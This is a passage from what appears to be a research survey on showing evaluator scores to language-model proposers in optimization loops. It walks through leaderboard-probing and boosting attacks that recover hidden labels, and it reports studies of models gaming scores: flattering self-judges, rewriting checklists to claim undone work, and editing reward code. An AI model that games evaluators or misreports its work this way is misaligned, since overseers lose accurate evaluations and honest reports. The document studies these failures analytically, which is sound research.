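Buckets of equal width work particularly badly for a score with a very large range. In OPRO's line-fitting test, *x* runs from 1 to 50. If the objective is the sum of squared errors, a slope that is wrong by 10 adds 10² × (1² + 2² + … + 50²), or about 4.3 million. A slope that is wrong by 2 adds about 172,000, and an intercept that is wrong by 1 adds only 50. Twenty equal buckets between 0 and 4.3 million would each be 215,000 wide, so the last two solutions would share the lowest bucket with the exact answer. Rounding to two significant figures would give all four solutions different scores.

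When all the scores begin with the same digits, the display can show how far each one is from the best. If the best score is 2.6200, then 2.6172 and 2.6193 are 28 and 7 ten-thousandths below it. These numbers are shorter and lose no precision, but the controlling program has to recalculate them whenever a new best candidate appears.

### How models read long decimals

Long decimals take up more of the prompt and may be harder for a model to compare. The tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens a model processes, usually breaks a long string of digits into several tokens. A tokenizer that groups up to three digits at a time would turn 0.4378929557544995 into eight tokens, with the digits after the point split into 437, 892, 955, 754, 499 and 5. The rounded value 0.44 would need only three.

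The tokens in two scores don't always line up by place value. With some tokenizers, 0.5 ends in the token "5" and 0.438 ends in "438", although 0.5 is larger. Printing both to three decimals gives "500" and "438", which are easier to compare. Models can learn to compare numbers of different lengths, but the difficulty depends on the tokenizer, since some split every number into single digits.

Lange and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that tokenizers handled high-precision numbers poorly. The token count could vary from one number to another, which they believe makes it harder for the model to spot an improving sequence. EvoLLM therefore writes coordinates as whole numbers. Its example prompt also rounds the objective values to two decimals, so the long number above appears as 0.44.

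In a comparison with EvoLLM, an earlier method that gives the model raw numbers in ordinary text improved at first but then kept taking steps too large to close in on the best point. The two methods' prompts differ in more than their number format, so the format may explain only part of this result.

In another test, Lange and colleagues varied how finely EvoLLM divides its search range, which runs from −3 to 3. They tried 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 bins with two PaLM 2 models. Results on the Sphere function improved up to 1,000 bins and got worse at 10,000, while results on Rosenbrock showed no clear trend. The researchers attribute the decline to tokenization, saying that most common tokenizers represent whole numbers as single tokens only up to about 1,000.

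This test changed the precision of the candidates, so it doesn't establish how precise the scores should be. With 50 bins, neighbouring coordinates are 0.12 apart, and the proposer can't name a point between them. Rounding the scores would leave every point available and only make it harder to tell which points are better. The test also used PaLM 2 models, which date from 2023, and newer models may handle long numbers better.

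### One total or several results

A total can hide useful information no matter how many digits it has. One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks was to reorder a table so that a language model reading it row by row could reuse more of its earlier computation. The score was:

0.95 × hit rate + 0.05/(1 + runtime)

The hit rate measures how much of the text the model can reuse, and the runtime is the time taken to reorder the table. The score rises by 0.012 if the runtime falls from 10 seconds to 2, or if the hit rate rises by 1.3 percentage points. The proposer can't tell from the total score alone which happened, but the evaluator also reported the runtime and the hit rate on each dataset.

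*RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for document-retrieval programs, uses a similar arrangement. The controlling program samples candidates by a single weighted total, while the proposer sees two accuracy measures and the running time for every dataset. The total provides the single ranking that selection requires, and the detailed results help the proposer decide what to change.

Cheng and colleagues tested different amounts of feedback on a scheduling task. The candidates were policies for running jobs on spot instances, which are cheap cloud computers that the provider can withdraw at any time. The policy had to meet each job's deadline at the lowest cost.

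| Feedback | What the proposer saw | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Aggregate cost only | 7.7% |
| Moderate | The five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Detailed | Several measures for every recorded pattern of availability | 10.2% |

The researchers conclude that specific feedback helps but that too much leads to overfitting, meaning policies tailored to particular availability records. They don't test this directly by comparing the three versions on familiar and new records. It's also possible that the important facts were hard to find in the longest version, while the moderate one singled out the cases that most needed attention.

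The paper also doesn't report how many times this ablation was run. In its main tests on the same task, three runs of OpenEvolve with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of about 3.7% of the average cost. The gap between moderate and detailed feedback is only 2.8 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The 5.3-point gap between minimal and moderate feedback is better evidence, though still from a single task.

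Cheng and colleagues also credit per-case feedback for GEPA's success on four tasks where the evaluator returns several results. GEPA had the best average on all four with GPT-5 as the proposer, but with Gemini 3 Pro it came first outright only on the spot-instance task and tied for first on one other. GEPA also chooses parents differently from the other two systems, which could account for some of its advantage.

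A bare total can be misleading when a candidate fails. A program that runs out of time gets the lowest possible score, whether or not its underlying idea was good. In the table-reordering task, one candidate exceeded a 600-second limit. After an automatic repair step, it ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

### Linking results to changes in the program

Lin and colleagues measured how much the proposer benefits from seeing separate metrics, and then from knowing which parts of a program had changed. Their candidates are programs that retrieve documents for a query and use a language model to rank them by relevance. The score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten.

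The baseline, AdaEvolve, already shows the proposer total scores and how earlier changes to the parent affected them. The first addition was a set of separate metrics, including the best ranking score possible with the retrieved documents. Unlike a total, this maximum helps locate the problem. If it is low, the program needs better retrieval, and if it is high but the actual score is low, the ranking step is at fault.

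The second addition was a record of each edit. The controlling program compares a new program *p*′ with its parent *p*, function by function and constant by constant, and stores two things:

*C* = {*n* : *p*[*n*] ≠ *p*′[*n*]} and Δ = *μ*(*p*′) − *μ*(*p*)

Here *p*[*n*] is the code of component *n*, and *μ* is the list of all metrics. *C* lists the components that changed, and Δ gives the change in every metric. The prompt contains the ten latest records. When the search stalls, the proposer instead gets comparisons with the original program, so that one bad step doesn't hide the progress made over a series of edits. If an edit changes three functions, the record covers all three together, and the proposer still has to work out which one mattered.

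The table gives the average test scores from three runs on each of three datasets.

| Feedback | Biology | LeetCode | TheoremQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total scores | 0.581 | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.358 |
| Separate metrics | 0.635 | 0.208 | 0.302 | 0.382 |
| Metrics and changed components | 0.613 | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.403 |

On average, each addition accounts for about half of the gain, but separate metrics did almost nothing on the LeetCode dataset, and the edit records slightly lowered the score on biology. Standard deviations between runs reached 0.060, so some of these differences are probably noise.

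The method seems to help most when a task has several competing measures. It did no better than AdaEvolve on circle packing, which has a single score. It averaged 0.698 against AdaEvolve's 0.651 on a signal-processing task, where a filter that removes more noise also reacts more slowly to real changes.

Showing the model a metric doesn't make the search optimize it. Lin and colleagues' edit records included token use, but when the score covered only ranking quality, their programs used 71,800 tokens per query, compared with 53,700 for AdaEvolve's. When the score also rewarded saving tokens, their programs used about 12,700 and AdaEvolve's about 14,200.

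An ablation in *CoEvoP&R* (2026) also supports using fuller records. The system, which searches for better objectives to guide chip layout, did worse when its archive held only total scores or only metrics than when the archive also held traces of individual components and a memory of failures.

*Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) tests a recent proposer, GPT-6 Astra, but its results are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra writes programs that control how an image generator reuses its layers. In one version of the search it saw only scores, and in another it could also write code to inspect the generator's internal behaviour. The table shows the programs chosen for speed and for quality. GenEval measures how well images match the objects and colours in a request.

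| Feedback and priority | GenEval | Trillion operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only, speed | 52.41 | 11.99 |
| Scores and diagnostics, speed | 60.54 | 19.56 |
| Scores only, quality | 57.63 | 22.08 |
| Scores and diagnostics, quality | 60.98 | 27.13 |

Diagnostics led to programs that produced better images but used more computation. The search that used only scores did better on a combined measure of quality and speed during development, at 1.192 against 0.946. The researchers consider the 1.192 inflated because that search's speed program cut the number of generation steps and so used very little computation. The diagnostics may therefore have moved the search towards a different trade-off between quality and speed as well as improving it.

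Each version ran only once, which adds doubt. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared three search strategies on five tasks and found that the strategies ranked differently in single runs than in repeated runs.

Adding measures to the objective can also lower the score on an individual measure. In *Evolving Loop Programs*, a search that optimized for GenEval alone reached 63.15, higher than any program in the table. A search that optimized only for a second image benchmark slightly improved the score on that benchmark but reached just 56.09 on GenEval. These searches also changed how the controlling program ranked candidates, so the difference is not due only to the scores shown to the model.

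### Scores and written advice

Written advice can give the proposer details that a numeric score leaves out. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evolution without an Oracle* with MADE, a system that uses a language model as its evaluator. MADE first splits a request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. The evaluator then marks each requirement and writes advice on what to fix. The score is the share of requirements met.

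On MatPlotBench, the proposer writes code to draw a chart, and the judge rates the chart's similarity to a reference image from 0 to 100. The full system, which gives the proposer both advice and the score, reached 59.85. When Zhao and colleagues removed the advice and passed on only the score, the result fell to 54.30. A single attempt by GPT-4.1 mini scored 46.20, so the search without advice kept about 60% of the full system's gain over a single attempt.

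That 60% does not measure the effect of the score alone, because MADE also keeps four candidates at a time and selects among them over three rounds, which would help even if the proposer saw no feedback. Zhao and colleagues did not test a version that hid both the score and the advice, or one that gave a plain list of failed requirements. Such a list might provide much of the same benefit. If a chart meets three of four requirements, a score of 0.75 shows that one is missing, and a list would also show which one.

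The judge's scores are themselves noisy, especially for poor charts. When the researchers slightly distorted the chart images, charts with lower average scores received less consistent ratings. The correlation between a chart's average score and the spread of its scores was −0.57. Showing two decimals would therefore overstate the accuracy of low scores more than that of high scores. Averaging five ratings raised consistency from 0.933 to 0.986 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

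Advice can also be wrong. ShinkaEvolve periodically asks a language model to summarize which strategies have worked and recommend what to try next. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, this advice helped on a task of assigning models to graphics processors by steering the search away from methods that had stopped improving. On a task of copying data cheaply between cloud providers, it recommended reusing network connections to save money but overlooked the congestion this causes, and scores fell. Printed scores could serve as a check, because they would show the proposer that programs following the advice were doing worse.

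## Can the model learn how the evaluator works from scores alone?

A long enough series of scores can reveal a lot about a hidden test, sometimes including the right answer to every question. A language model may not extract that information during a search, however. In experiments, models have used scores to get closer to hidden targets, but there is much less evidence that they work out hidden scoring rules.

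### Finding single answers

Suppose a candidate is a list of answers to 261 yes-or-no questions, the number of questions in OPRO's school arithmetic runs. The evaluator uses the same questions every time and returns the exact accuracy. If the proposer changes one answer, the score rises or falls by 1/261, or 0.38 percentage points, which shows whether the new answer is right. After seeing scores for the first list and for 261 lists that each change a different answer, the proposer could write a perfect list without reading any of the questions.

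Rounding hides most of these changes. If the starting score is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a 0.38-point change alters the displayed score about 38% of the time when scores are rounded to whole percentages, and about 8% of the time when they are grouped into five-point buckets.

The proposer can get around this by moving to the edge of a bucket. It changes one answer at a time, keeping every change, until the displayed score moves. If the score rises, the previous list was one right answer short of the next bucket. When the proposer goes back to that list and changes any one answer, the displayed score rises only if the new answer is right. Reaching the edge of a five-point bucket might take a few dozen submissions, but after that each submission tests one answer, just as with exact scores.

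Changing several answers at once can be even more efficient. An exact score on 261 questions has 262 possible values, so it provides at most log₂ 262 ≈ 8 bits. If yes and no are equally likely, the answers contain 261 bits, so the proposer needs at least 33 scores to learn them all. The table gives the corresponding limits for rounded scores.

| Displayed score | Single changes that alter it | Most bits per score | Fewest scores that could reveal 261 answers |
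|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 8.0 | 33 |
| Whole percentages | 38% | 6.7 | 40 |
| 20 buckets | 8% | 4.3 | 61 |

No real strategy would reach these limits, because they assume that every possible score is equally likely. Random lists mostly score near 50%, and the exact score of a random list provides about 5 bits. But the table shows that buckets hide a single change much better than they limit the total information.

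Some scoring rules let contestants probe far more efficiently than accuracy does. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, recovered all 512 hidden labels in a contest to classify cervical scans, using fewer than 100 submissions and no image classifier. Contestants gave a probability for each of three categories, and the score was the log-loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave the right category.

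The attacker chooses probabilities so that each combination of labels produces a different total. In an example with two scans, the possible penalties are 2, 1 or about 0.7 for one scan and 8, 4 or about 0.02 for the other. If the average is 3, the penalties must add up to 6. Only 2 + 4 gives that total, so the attacker learns both labels from one number. In the contest, Whitehill tested up to six scans at a time, which have 3⁶ = 729 possible labelings. With seven, some labelings would have had log-losses too close to tell apart reliably. The submission reached fourth place out of 848, then fell to 225th when the organisers added scans that had not counted towards the earlier scores.

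Scores based on ranking can also leak labels. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) examines AUC, which measures how well predictions rank positive cases above negative ones. A contestant who already has good predictions and knows how common each class is can use the score to identify a few labels with certainty.

All these methods depend on a stable evaluator that uses the same cases each time. They also work best when each question has few possible answers. GSM8K's answers are numbers, so a wrong guess usually rules out only one of many possible answers.

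### Why a program can do this and an instruction mostly can't

A program can treat each test case differently, using a table of answers or a branch that runs only when the input has a certain length. The proposer can write such a program without seeing the test cases. For example, the program can convert each question's text into a number by a fixed calculation, then answer "yes" if the number is even. The proposer can then reverse the answer for one number, which changes only the questions that produce that number, and tell from the score whether the change helped.

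The evaluator sometimes makes this easier by giving the program information that identifies the case it is running. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied searches for fast programs on graphics processors, where each program receives settings such as the problem size. Several winning programs checked for the tested settings and ran special code for them. However, the models saw the speed and correctness for every tested setting, so they did not have to infer anything from a single total.

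An instruction in a prompt optimizer normally applies to every question, so the proposer can't control each answer separately. If new wording fixes 27 of the 261 answers and spoils 25 others, the proposer can't reverse the losses while keeping the gains.

A proposer that sees a sample question could still write "If the question is about Anna's apples, answer 18." An OPRO instruction could include the three solved sample questions from the meta-prompt, which would add 1.1 points if the small model had been getting all three wrong. A very long prompt could include many more, but it would look quite different from the short, general instructions that OPRO usually finds.

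Experiments on machine-learning research agents also suggest that successful strategies usually generalize. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Claude improve training programs for eight datasets. The agents could see each trained model's validation score but not the validation examples. Over up to several hundred attempts, validation scores stayed close to scores on separate held-out data.

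The researchers then summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent, which came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Such a short summary probably could not have conveyed a strategy that depended on many individual validation answers. Thirty-two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle encode about 530 bits, enough for 261 yes-or-no answers, but the agent would have to know the code to read them. The smallest validation sets also had 5,000 examples, which makes overfitting harder than with 261.

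### The boosting attack

A contestant can also raise a score on a hidden test by combining random guesses. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe this attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning contests. For yes-or-no labels, it has four steps:

1. Write *k* random lists of answers.
2. Submit them all and record their scores.
3. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
4. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give.

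A kept list happens to match slightly more than half of the answers to the scored questions. On *n* questions, a random list's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), and the lists in the upper half average about 0.4/√*n* above 50%. With 261 questions, that is 52.5%. The majority vote combines many of these small advantages into a larger one.

Blum and Hardt prove that with probability 2/3, the final list's error rate is at most 1/2 − *c*√(*k*/*n*), for some positive constant *c* that they don't specify. Under a normal approximation, the expected accuracy is Φ(0.56√(*k*/*n*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *k* is much smaller than *n*, this is about 0.5 + 0.22√(*k*/*n*), so quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the gain over 0.5. The table applies the full formula to two test sizes.

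| Random lists submitted | Accuracy on 261 scored questions | Accuracy on 4,000 scored questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 54% | 50% |
| 400 | 76% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 92% | 64% | 50% |

The last row uses as many submissions as a default OPRO run has candidates. The final list would get an excellent score on a 261-question test without containing any knowledge of the subject. Blum and Hardt's own simulation used 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. The attack raised the public score, but accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

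Rounding the scores offers little protection against this attack. The proof only requires scores accurate to within 1/√*n*, which is 6.2 percentage points for 261 questions. The attack uses only whether each list scored above 50%, so five-point buckets with a boundary at 50 would not weaken it.

Probing single answers is more efficient when the scores are exact, because 262 submissions reveal every answer, while the boosting attack would reach only about 71% with the same number. But with boosting, the contestant can submit all the random lists together and use the scores only at the end, since no list depends on an earlier score.

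Gallego proves that when the solutions are programs, comparisons between them are enough to learn about the evaluator, even if no scores are shown. Suppose a program can sort test cases into groups and do well or badly on each group at will. The proposer picks two groups that are equally common in general and submits a program that does well on the first and badly on the second. If it beats a neutral program, the test happens to contain more cases from the first group. The proposer repeats this with other pairs, then combines the winning choices into one program. With 261 cases, 64 groups and programs that can be always right or always wrong within a group, 32 comparisons would inflate the score by about 14 points on average without changing performance on new cases.

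A language model is unlikely to write 1,600 random lists and count the votes within its prompt, although it could write code to do so. An evolutionary search might produce a weaker version of the same effect without deliberate calculation. If the controlling program keeps answer lists that score well and the proposer combines them, right answers become more common in the lists that remain, even if the proposer never sees the scores.

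People don't always exploit such leaks. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to the public leaderboard in a real contest to predict photo quality, which had 1,785 processed submissions from 200 teams. They still propose a defence, the Ladder mechanism, which reports a new score only after a clear improvement.

### Hidden numbers in OPRO's regression task

Language models can use past scores to find a hidden target when the task has a simple structure. For example, in the line-fitting test by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, the model received past pairs of slope *w* and intercept *b* with their objective values but no formula. Each run started from five random pairs with both numbers between 10 and 20, and the model proposed up to eight new pairs in each step.

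The table shows five of the seven targets tested. Each entry gives the average, over five runs, of how many steps the model took and how many different pairs it tried before it found the best pair.

| Hidden *w* and *b* | text-bison | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 14 | 5.8 steps, 40.0 pairs | 7.6 steps, 36.0 pairs | 4.0 steps, 17.2 pairs |
| 3 and 5 | 9.8 steps, 55.8 pairs | 10.8 steps, 39.6 pairs | 12.2 steps, 33.0 pairs |
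| 25 and 23 | 19.6 steps, 104.0 pairs | 26.4 steps, 78.6 pairs | 12.2 steps, 44.2 pairs |
| 2 and 30 | 31.4 steps, 126.4 pairs | 42.8 steps, 125.6 pairs | 38.0 steps, 99.0 pairs |
| 36 and −1 | 35.8 steps, 174.0 pairs | 45.4 steps, 142.2 pairs | 50.4 steps, 116.4 pairs |

GPT-4 did clearly better than blind guessing. There are 121 whole-number pairs with both numbers between 10 and 20, so trying them in random order would take 61 attempts on average. GPT-4 needed 17 to 26 attempts for the three targets in that range.

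But the models probably didn't work out the scoring rule. If the objective is the sum of squared errors, it is a quadratic function of *w* and *b* with six unknown coefficients. Accurate values for six suitable pairs would determine the coefficients, and simple algebra would then give the best pair. The models started with five pairs, so a solver that recognised the form of the rule would need only one more to calculate the answer.

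Such a solver would also find distant targets as quickly as near ones. All three models took much longer when the target was far from the starting region, which suggests that they were moving step by step in whatever direction had lowered the objective. The ranking of past pairs might have been enough for them to do this, but Yang and colleagues did not run this task with the values hidden.

### A hidden text

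Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on a task whose answers it could not already know. For each of 30 research papers published after its training data ended, they gave the model only the title and asked it to write the abstract. After each attempt, the model received one number, ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The model's earlier attempts and scores stayed in its prompt.

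| Method | ROUGE recall |
|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 independent attempts | 0.44 |
| Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own attempts | 0.45 |
| Reflexion, in which the model writes lessons from its attempts | 0.46 |
| Earlier attempts with scores, 200 rounds | 0.59 |

The improvement over independent attempts can't come from drawing more samples, because the independent attempts used about five times as many. Self-Refine did not use the score and stopped improving within a few rounds. Reflexion did only slightly better. Song and colleagues attribute this to the model relying on its own written comments.

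A model could use the scores to identify individual words, much as it can use them to identify answers to yes-or-no questions. If the hidden abstract has 150 words and the measure counts single words, adding one missing word raises the recall by 0.67 points, while adding a word that isn't in the abstract leaves it unchanged. A model that tested one word per round could therefore list words from a text it had never seen, though the results don't show whether GPT-4.1 mini did anything so systematic.

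The same property lets the model raise its score without learning much about the paper. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so a longer abstract with many likely terms tends to score higher. Suppose a 150-word attempt contains 66 of the real abstract's 150 words, for a recall of 0.44. A 400-word attempt that contains 88 of them gets 0.59, even though only 22% of its own words match, down from 44%.

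Song and colleagues don't report a control for length in this test, so the rise to 0.59 may reflect better guesses about the paper, longer abstracts, or both. Limiting every attempt to the same length would help separate the two explanations, as would reporting precision, the share of the new text's words that appear in the real abstract. The test also has no version that uses the same prompts without the scores, so some of the gain might come from the model reading and varying its earlier attempts.

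In WordPolo, the secret-word game described earlier, GPT-4.1 often found the word with only a similarity rank as feedback. This is cleaner evidence that a model can infer a target, but the players knew what the rank measured, so they didn't have to work out the scoring rule.

### Learning the target or learning a quirk

A high score alone can't show whether a candidate met the designer's goal or benefited from a flaw in the scoring. For example, the arithmetic evaluator accepts an answer if the right number appears anywhere in the output. A proposer might see that "Think step by step." scored 71.75 and "List every whole number from 0 to 10,000, then answer." scored 99. Listing numbers might help the small model calculate, or the evaluator might be searching the whole output, and the scores fit both explanations equally well.

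The candidate "List every whole number from 0 to 10,000 and do not answer the question" could distinguish the two explanations. It should score close to zero if listing only helps with calculation, but still about 99 if the evaluator searches the whole output. A proposer trying to learn how the evaluator works would test such an instruction, but one asked for the highest possible score has little reason to.

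Optimization loops usually show the model only the highest-scoring past candidates, which makes it harder to infer how the evaluator works. OPRO's meta-prompt contains only the best 20 instructions, so the model never sees a candidate that scored zero, even if that result would help explain the evaluator. The candidates it does see often share several features, and it may not be able to tell from the scores which of these matter.

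The model can also mistake a chance pattern for the scoring rule and give an explanation that sounds plausible but is wrong. Suppose there are a thousand irrelevant features, such as a particular word or punctuation mark, and each appears in three of the 20 instructions. There are 1,140 ways to choose three instructions from 20, so about one of these features would pick out exactly the top three by luck.

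Asking the model to predict scores would test whether it has learned how the evaluator works better than checking whether its scores rise. Researchers could add a hidden bonus, such as 10 points for any instruction that contains a number, and show the model only instructions and their scores. They would then ask it to predict the scores of new instructions, including poor ones with a number and good ones without. A control model would see the same instructions with shuffled scores. If only the model shown the true scores predicted the bonus, it must have learned the rule from those scores and not just copied successful candidates.

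### Has a model inferred a hidden scoring rule?

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which a model stated or deliberately used a hidden scoring rule it had inferred from candidates and total scores alone. The closest case is in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), which used GEPA to improve the instructions given to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 as the proposer.

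In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The evaluator rewarded the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest. One type of hint was a fake earlier conversation in which the assistant had already chosen an answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote an instruction that described the rule almost exactly. The instruction was to repeat any previous answer, even a wrong one, and it included the warning "Changing your answer results in a score of 0.0."

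GEPA gave the proposer much more information than a total score, showing it each question, the response and its reward. If a correct answer gets 0 on a question with a hint and the hinted answer gets 1 on a similar question, the rule is fairly easy to guess. An instruction that led to perfect accuracy would average 0.50, and that average alone would not show that every failure involved a hint.

In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll also told the proposer to look for ways to exploit the reward, because the proposers seemed reluctant to suggest exploits. The results therefore show that current models can describe a scoring flaw when they have detailed evidence and a reason to look for it, but not that they would find it from a list of instructions and percentages.

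Agents that can inspect their environment have other ways to learn about an evaluator. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models can run commands and read files, so they may find a benchmark script or the code that reads their answers. A model could therefore exploit the evaluator without inferring anything from scores.

A search can also exploit a scoring flaw that no model has identified. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer whose candidates came to imitate wording that a judge model favoured. Nothing in the record of earlier changes pointed to the judge's sensitivity to keywords. The proposer might have noticed a pattern in the feedback, but selection alone could have produced the same result.

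## Do visible scores lead to exploits of the evaluator?

Researchers have found many exploits in systems that show scores to a language model, but none of the studies below changed only the score display and counted exploits. The exploits usually have other possible causes too. Selection can preserve an exploit that arose by accident, the model may have access to the evaluator's code, and the task description may reveal what earns points.

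Selection alone could account for many exploits. If each new candidate had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an exploit, whatever the prompt contained, at least one exploit would appear in about 80% of default OPRO runs, which produce 1,600 candidates each. If visible scores doubled that chance, the share would rise to 96%. An exploit in a single long run is therefore very weak evidence that showing scores contributed.

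### Training and test accuracy in OPRO

The gaps of 5% to 20% between OPRO's training and test accuracies are evidence of sample overfitting, and luck in selecting the highest-scoring instruction could explain much of them. On a Big-Bench Hard task with 50 training questions, the score of an instruction with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points. If a search tested 100 equally good instructions with independent errors, the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average, or about 6 points with the 261 training questions from GSM8K. The real effect of luck is smaller, because OPRO tests all instructions on the same questions, so their errors partly coincide. But selection would produce some gap even if the proposer were not shown scores.

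Yang and colleagues measured validation accuracy in two settings, and in both it rose and fell with training accuracy. They argue that overfitting does less harm when all candidates overfit about equally, because the instruction with the best training score is still likely to be among the best on new questions.

An exploit such as the number-listing instruction from the first section would also score well on the validation questions. Validation scores that rise along with training scores are therefore evidence against severe overfitting to the training sample, but not against exploits.

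OPRO's ablation of the score display could have answered part of this question. A larger gap between training and test accuracy in the versions with scores would have suggested that showing scores increases overfitting. Yang and colleagues report accuracy curves for the three versions but don't compare these gaps.

### An essay judge with rising marks

Scores can also rise misleadingly when the system doesn't select among proposals. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise college application essays as the proposer (the "author"), while a second copy of the model scored them as the evaluator (the "judge"). Both had a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, with scores from 1 to 10. In each of five rounds, the judge gave scores and written advice, and the author used both to rewrite the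 essay.

The researchers started from 23 essays written by people and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities. Three annotators rated each draft using the same rubric, and no annotator saw more than one draft from the same series.

In Pan and colleagues' graphs, the GPT-3.5 judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Scores and ratings both kept improving only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but by less, and the human ratings of its later drafts rose. Pan and colleagues also cite a study from the same year by Xu and colleagues, in which models increasingly overrated their own work as they revised it.

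Selection can't explain the result, because each new draft replaced the previous one whatever its score. The experiment also doesn't show that the visible scores caused it, because the author saw scores in every condition, always together with advice on what to change.

The author and judge models each saw either one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations. With GPT-3.5, the gap between judge and human scores was clear when both models saw the same number of rounds, and wider when both saw three. When the models saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant.

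Visible scores alone don't easily explain this pattern. When the judge saw only one round of scores, an author that saw three rounds produced no significant gap, but an author that saw one round did produce a gap. However, each combination covered only 23 essays, so a gap that was not significant could still have been fairly large.

The judge's memory probably contributed a lot. A fresh copy of the judge, given each draft without any history, produced scores close to the human ratings, so the author had not found wording that would raise the model's scores in any context. The original judge may have given higher marks partly because its history showed that the author had followed its advice.

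An example in the paper's appendix fits this explanation. GPT-3.5's first revision of one essay mostly replaced words and phrases, such as changing "I have to go on!" to "I have to keep going", but the judge still raised the mark for detail from 5 to 8. The judge's marks were also noisy. Two rounds later, GPT-3.5 returned the essay unchanged, and the mark for detail fell from 9 to 7.

The researchers could have tested the effect of the scores by giving some authors the advice without the numbers. If the gap stayed the same, the scores would not be responsible for it. That result seems plausible, since authors can already learn from the advice what the judge favors.

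### Repeated attempts at tasks that reward cheating

Showing a model its reward and letting it try again can greatly increase cheating. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested four OpenAI models on tasks that Denison and colleagues designed to tempt models into cheating. In one task, the model gets a high reward only if it edits a checklist file to convince the user that it finished research tasks it has not done.

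When an attempt received a low reward, the researchers showed the model the reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The model then tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections still in the prompt. This repeated until the model received a high reward or ran out of attempts.

GPT-4o mini never cheated on this task in 10,000 independent attempts, but cheated in 2% of 512 sequences of repeated attempts. GPT-4o cheated in 0.2% of independent attempts. With repeated attempts, the rate for the other three models rose as high as 97%. The more capable models cheated more often and started after fewer attempts.

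More tries alone can't explain GPT-4o mini's result. The model didn't cheat in 10,000 attempts, so its true rate of cheating is probably below 0.03% per attempt. At that rate, ten independent attempts would include a successful cheat less than 0.3% of the time, but McKee-Reid and colleagues observed 2%.

However, in the repeated attempts the model saw its reward along with the text of its earlier attempts and a request to reflect. It could have inferred from the request alone that its attempt had fallen short. Removing only the reward would show how much the number added, and removing only the request would show whether the number was enough without it.

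The tasks also offered no honest way to get a high reward. Some models tried to finish the remaining checklist items, but according to the prompt it was already too late. A low reward was therefore a strong hint to try something dishonest. In most optimization loops, the proposer can also respond to a low score by honestly writing a better candidate, so the same display might lead to less cheating there.

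The model also needed access to files, because it could cheat only by changing one. In the hardest task, it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini ever did this successfully through repeated attempts alone. GPT-4o mini did it, though rarely, in two of three runs where it was first trained on successful cheats from easier tasks. That training changed the model's weights, so the result does not apply directly to a proposer with fixed weights.

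The two studies differ on whether stronger models are more prone to this problem. The gap was smaller for GPT-4's essays than for GPT-3.5's, while stronger models cheated more on the checklist. This may be because a stronger essay judge is harder to mislead, whereas the checklist's reward rule was the same for every model. A stronger proposer could therefore be riskier when the evaluator is a fixed program than when the evaluator improves with it.

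### Searching for loopholes without printed scores

A search can find many loopholes without showing the model any scores. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems and compared several ways of searching for high-scoring strategies. In one rule system, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination at the lowest possible fare. A known loophole is hidden-city ticketing, where the traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection.

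Thirty-two of the systems come from real regulations that institutions later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed these amendments and counted how many matched a loophole that the search had found. Another 20 systems have loopholes planted in realistic institutions, and the last 20 have the same loopholes in fictional worlds.

One of the search methods adapts the genetic algorithm version of EvoPrompt, which hides scores from its proposer, to strategies instead of prompts. In the published algorithm, one call to the model combines the parent strategies and another changes the result. Both calls receive only the text of the strategies. The paper doesn't print the two prompts, so the claim that they contain no scores is an inference from the algorithm.

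The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each method could generate 60 strategies per system.

| Method | What earlier strategies affect | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | Nothing | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | The prompt adds rules that close loopholes already found | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
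| EvoPrompt-style search | High-scoring strategies become parents | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
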